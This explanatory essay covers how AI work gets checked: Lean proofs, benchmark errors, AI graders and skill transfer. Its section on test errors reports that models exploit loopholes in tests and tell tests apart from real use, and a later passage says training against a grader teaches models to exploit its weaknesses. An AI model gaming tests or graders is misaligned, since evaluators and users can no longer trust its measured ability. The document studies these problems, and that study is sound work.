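A Lean proof shows that the formal statement is true, but not that the statement matches the claim in the paper. Bolton Bailey noticed a typing error in a problem that OpenAI had used for an earlier system, where one line described the function $f$ instead of $g$ (forum exchange, Bailey and Polu, 2022). The system's proof was valid for the problem as typed, but Stanislas Polu, who had worked on the system, agreed that this problem was much easier than the intended one. A person still has to read the statement, though that takes far less time than reading the proof.

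Lean also cannot check whether an idea is new. After the August release, the mathematician Steven Miller said that one proof reused an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it. The AI Architect points out that he discovered this by reading the proof, which had already passed the automatic check.

Within mathematics, formal proof is still the strongest way to check an answer. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to write and verify the formal version. If translating proofs into Lean keeps getting cheaper, a larger share of results should have formal proofs. The method will help much less with most other work because it requires a precise statement of what counts as correct. Fred Brooks made the same objection to proofs of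 software in 1986.

### Errors in the tests that measure progress

Researchers use similar checkers to measure models, so a faulty one can distort the measured rate of progress as well as the training. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench run tests on a program after a model has changed it. Suppose that 10 of 100 such problems have tests that reject correct solutions because they require a detail missing from the instructions. A model that solves every problem should then score about 90. A higher score, such as 97, may be a sign that the model memorized the missing details from original solutions in its training data.

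Cheating causes a different problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in tests and tell a test apart from real use. Evaluators then have to decide how to count a run in which the model passed by cheating. Take 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 45 honest successes, 35 failures and 20 cases of cheating:

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Success rate |
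|---|---|
| As failure | 45% |
| Leaves those runs out | 56% |
| As success | 65% |

On a 50% time horizon like METR's, these tasks would count as too long for the model under the first method but within its reach under the other two, though its behavior was the same. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the rest. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, the true rate is closer to the first figure. Counting cheating as failure best describes what a user can rely on today, but it may understate what the model could do if trained not to cheat.

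### Models that grade models

Another language model might be able to check an answer when no program can. The company that He and colleagues studied already relies on AI reviewers, and it saw no jump in undone changes, which suggests that the arrangement works tolerably for ordinary code. But people still looked at two-thirds of the pull requests, so this doesn't test the AI reviewers by themselves.

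Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to find. According to a summary, reposted by OKX, of research by Yefan Zhou, Austin Xu and colleagues, weak models make obvious errors while strong ones produce elegant but wrong solutions. The summary also reports that a larger grader sometimes does only slightly better than a smaller one, but that a weak model could sometimes match a strong one when a grader selected its answers. So grading can help, but improving the grader may bring diminishing returns.

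The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, about a prominent result among the 722 manuscripts, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". This verdict is of little use unless we know how often the model rejects correct proofs, which experts could estimate by checking a random sample of its verdicts. Graders are easier to trust when they point to a specific fault, because a person can then check that one place. *To Err Is Human* (2025) takes this approach to published AI papers, using language models to look for objective mistakes rather than give an overall opinion.

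Training against a grader is harder than using one to sort finished answers. The developer rewards whatever the grader accepts, so the model learns to produce answers that exploit the grader's weaknesses. A grader that was right 95% of the time on ordinary answers may do much worse on these. Developers can check whether the rewarded answers really improved by using a second grader or human experts not involved in the training, but this brings back some of the slow checking they hoped to avoid.

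### Skills that might carry over

Training on checkable tasks could also help models with tasks that are hard to check. Someone who learns to notice contradictions while solving equations may also notice them in a legal argument. If models generalise in the same way, developers would not need a checker for every task.

There is some evidence from mathematics that a language model's ability can extend beyond the answers that are easiest to check. According to a forum post by Asher (2025), OpenAI's system did well at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad without using Lean. It wrote full proofs in ordinary language, which are harder to check than numerical answers. But expert graders can still mark Olympiad proofs quite reliably, so this is a small step towards tasks that are hard to check.

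The October manuscripts suggest that skills carry over unevenly. The model apparently found many valid proofs, but experts could not follow some of its explanations. Lean can check the proofs but not the explanations. There may still have been some progress on parts of the papers that Lean cannot check. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed better citations in the papers he looked at, and missing citations had been a main complaint about the August release.

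Results from office work were similar. Even the models that scored highest on Epoch AI's index fell short when they tried work done by Epoch AI's staff. Bengio and colleagues also found that models struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

None of this measures the carry-over directly, because developers also train models on human ratings and examples of good writing, and these could be why a new model gives better advice. A developer could measure the carry-over by training two copies of a model, one with additional mathematics and programming problems and one without, and asking experts to compare their essays and plans without knowing which copy wrote them.
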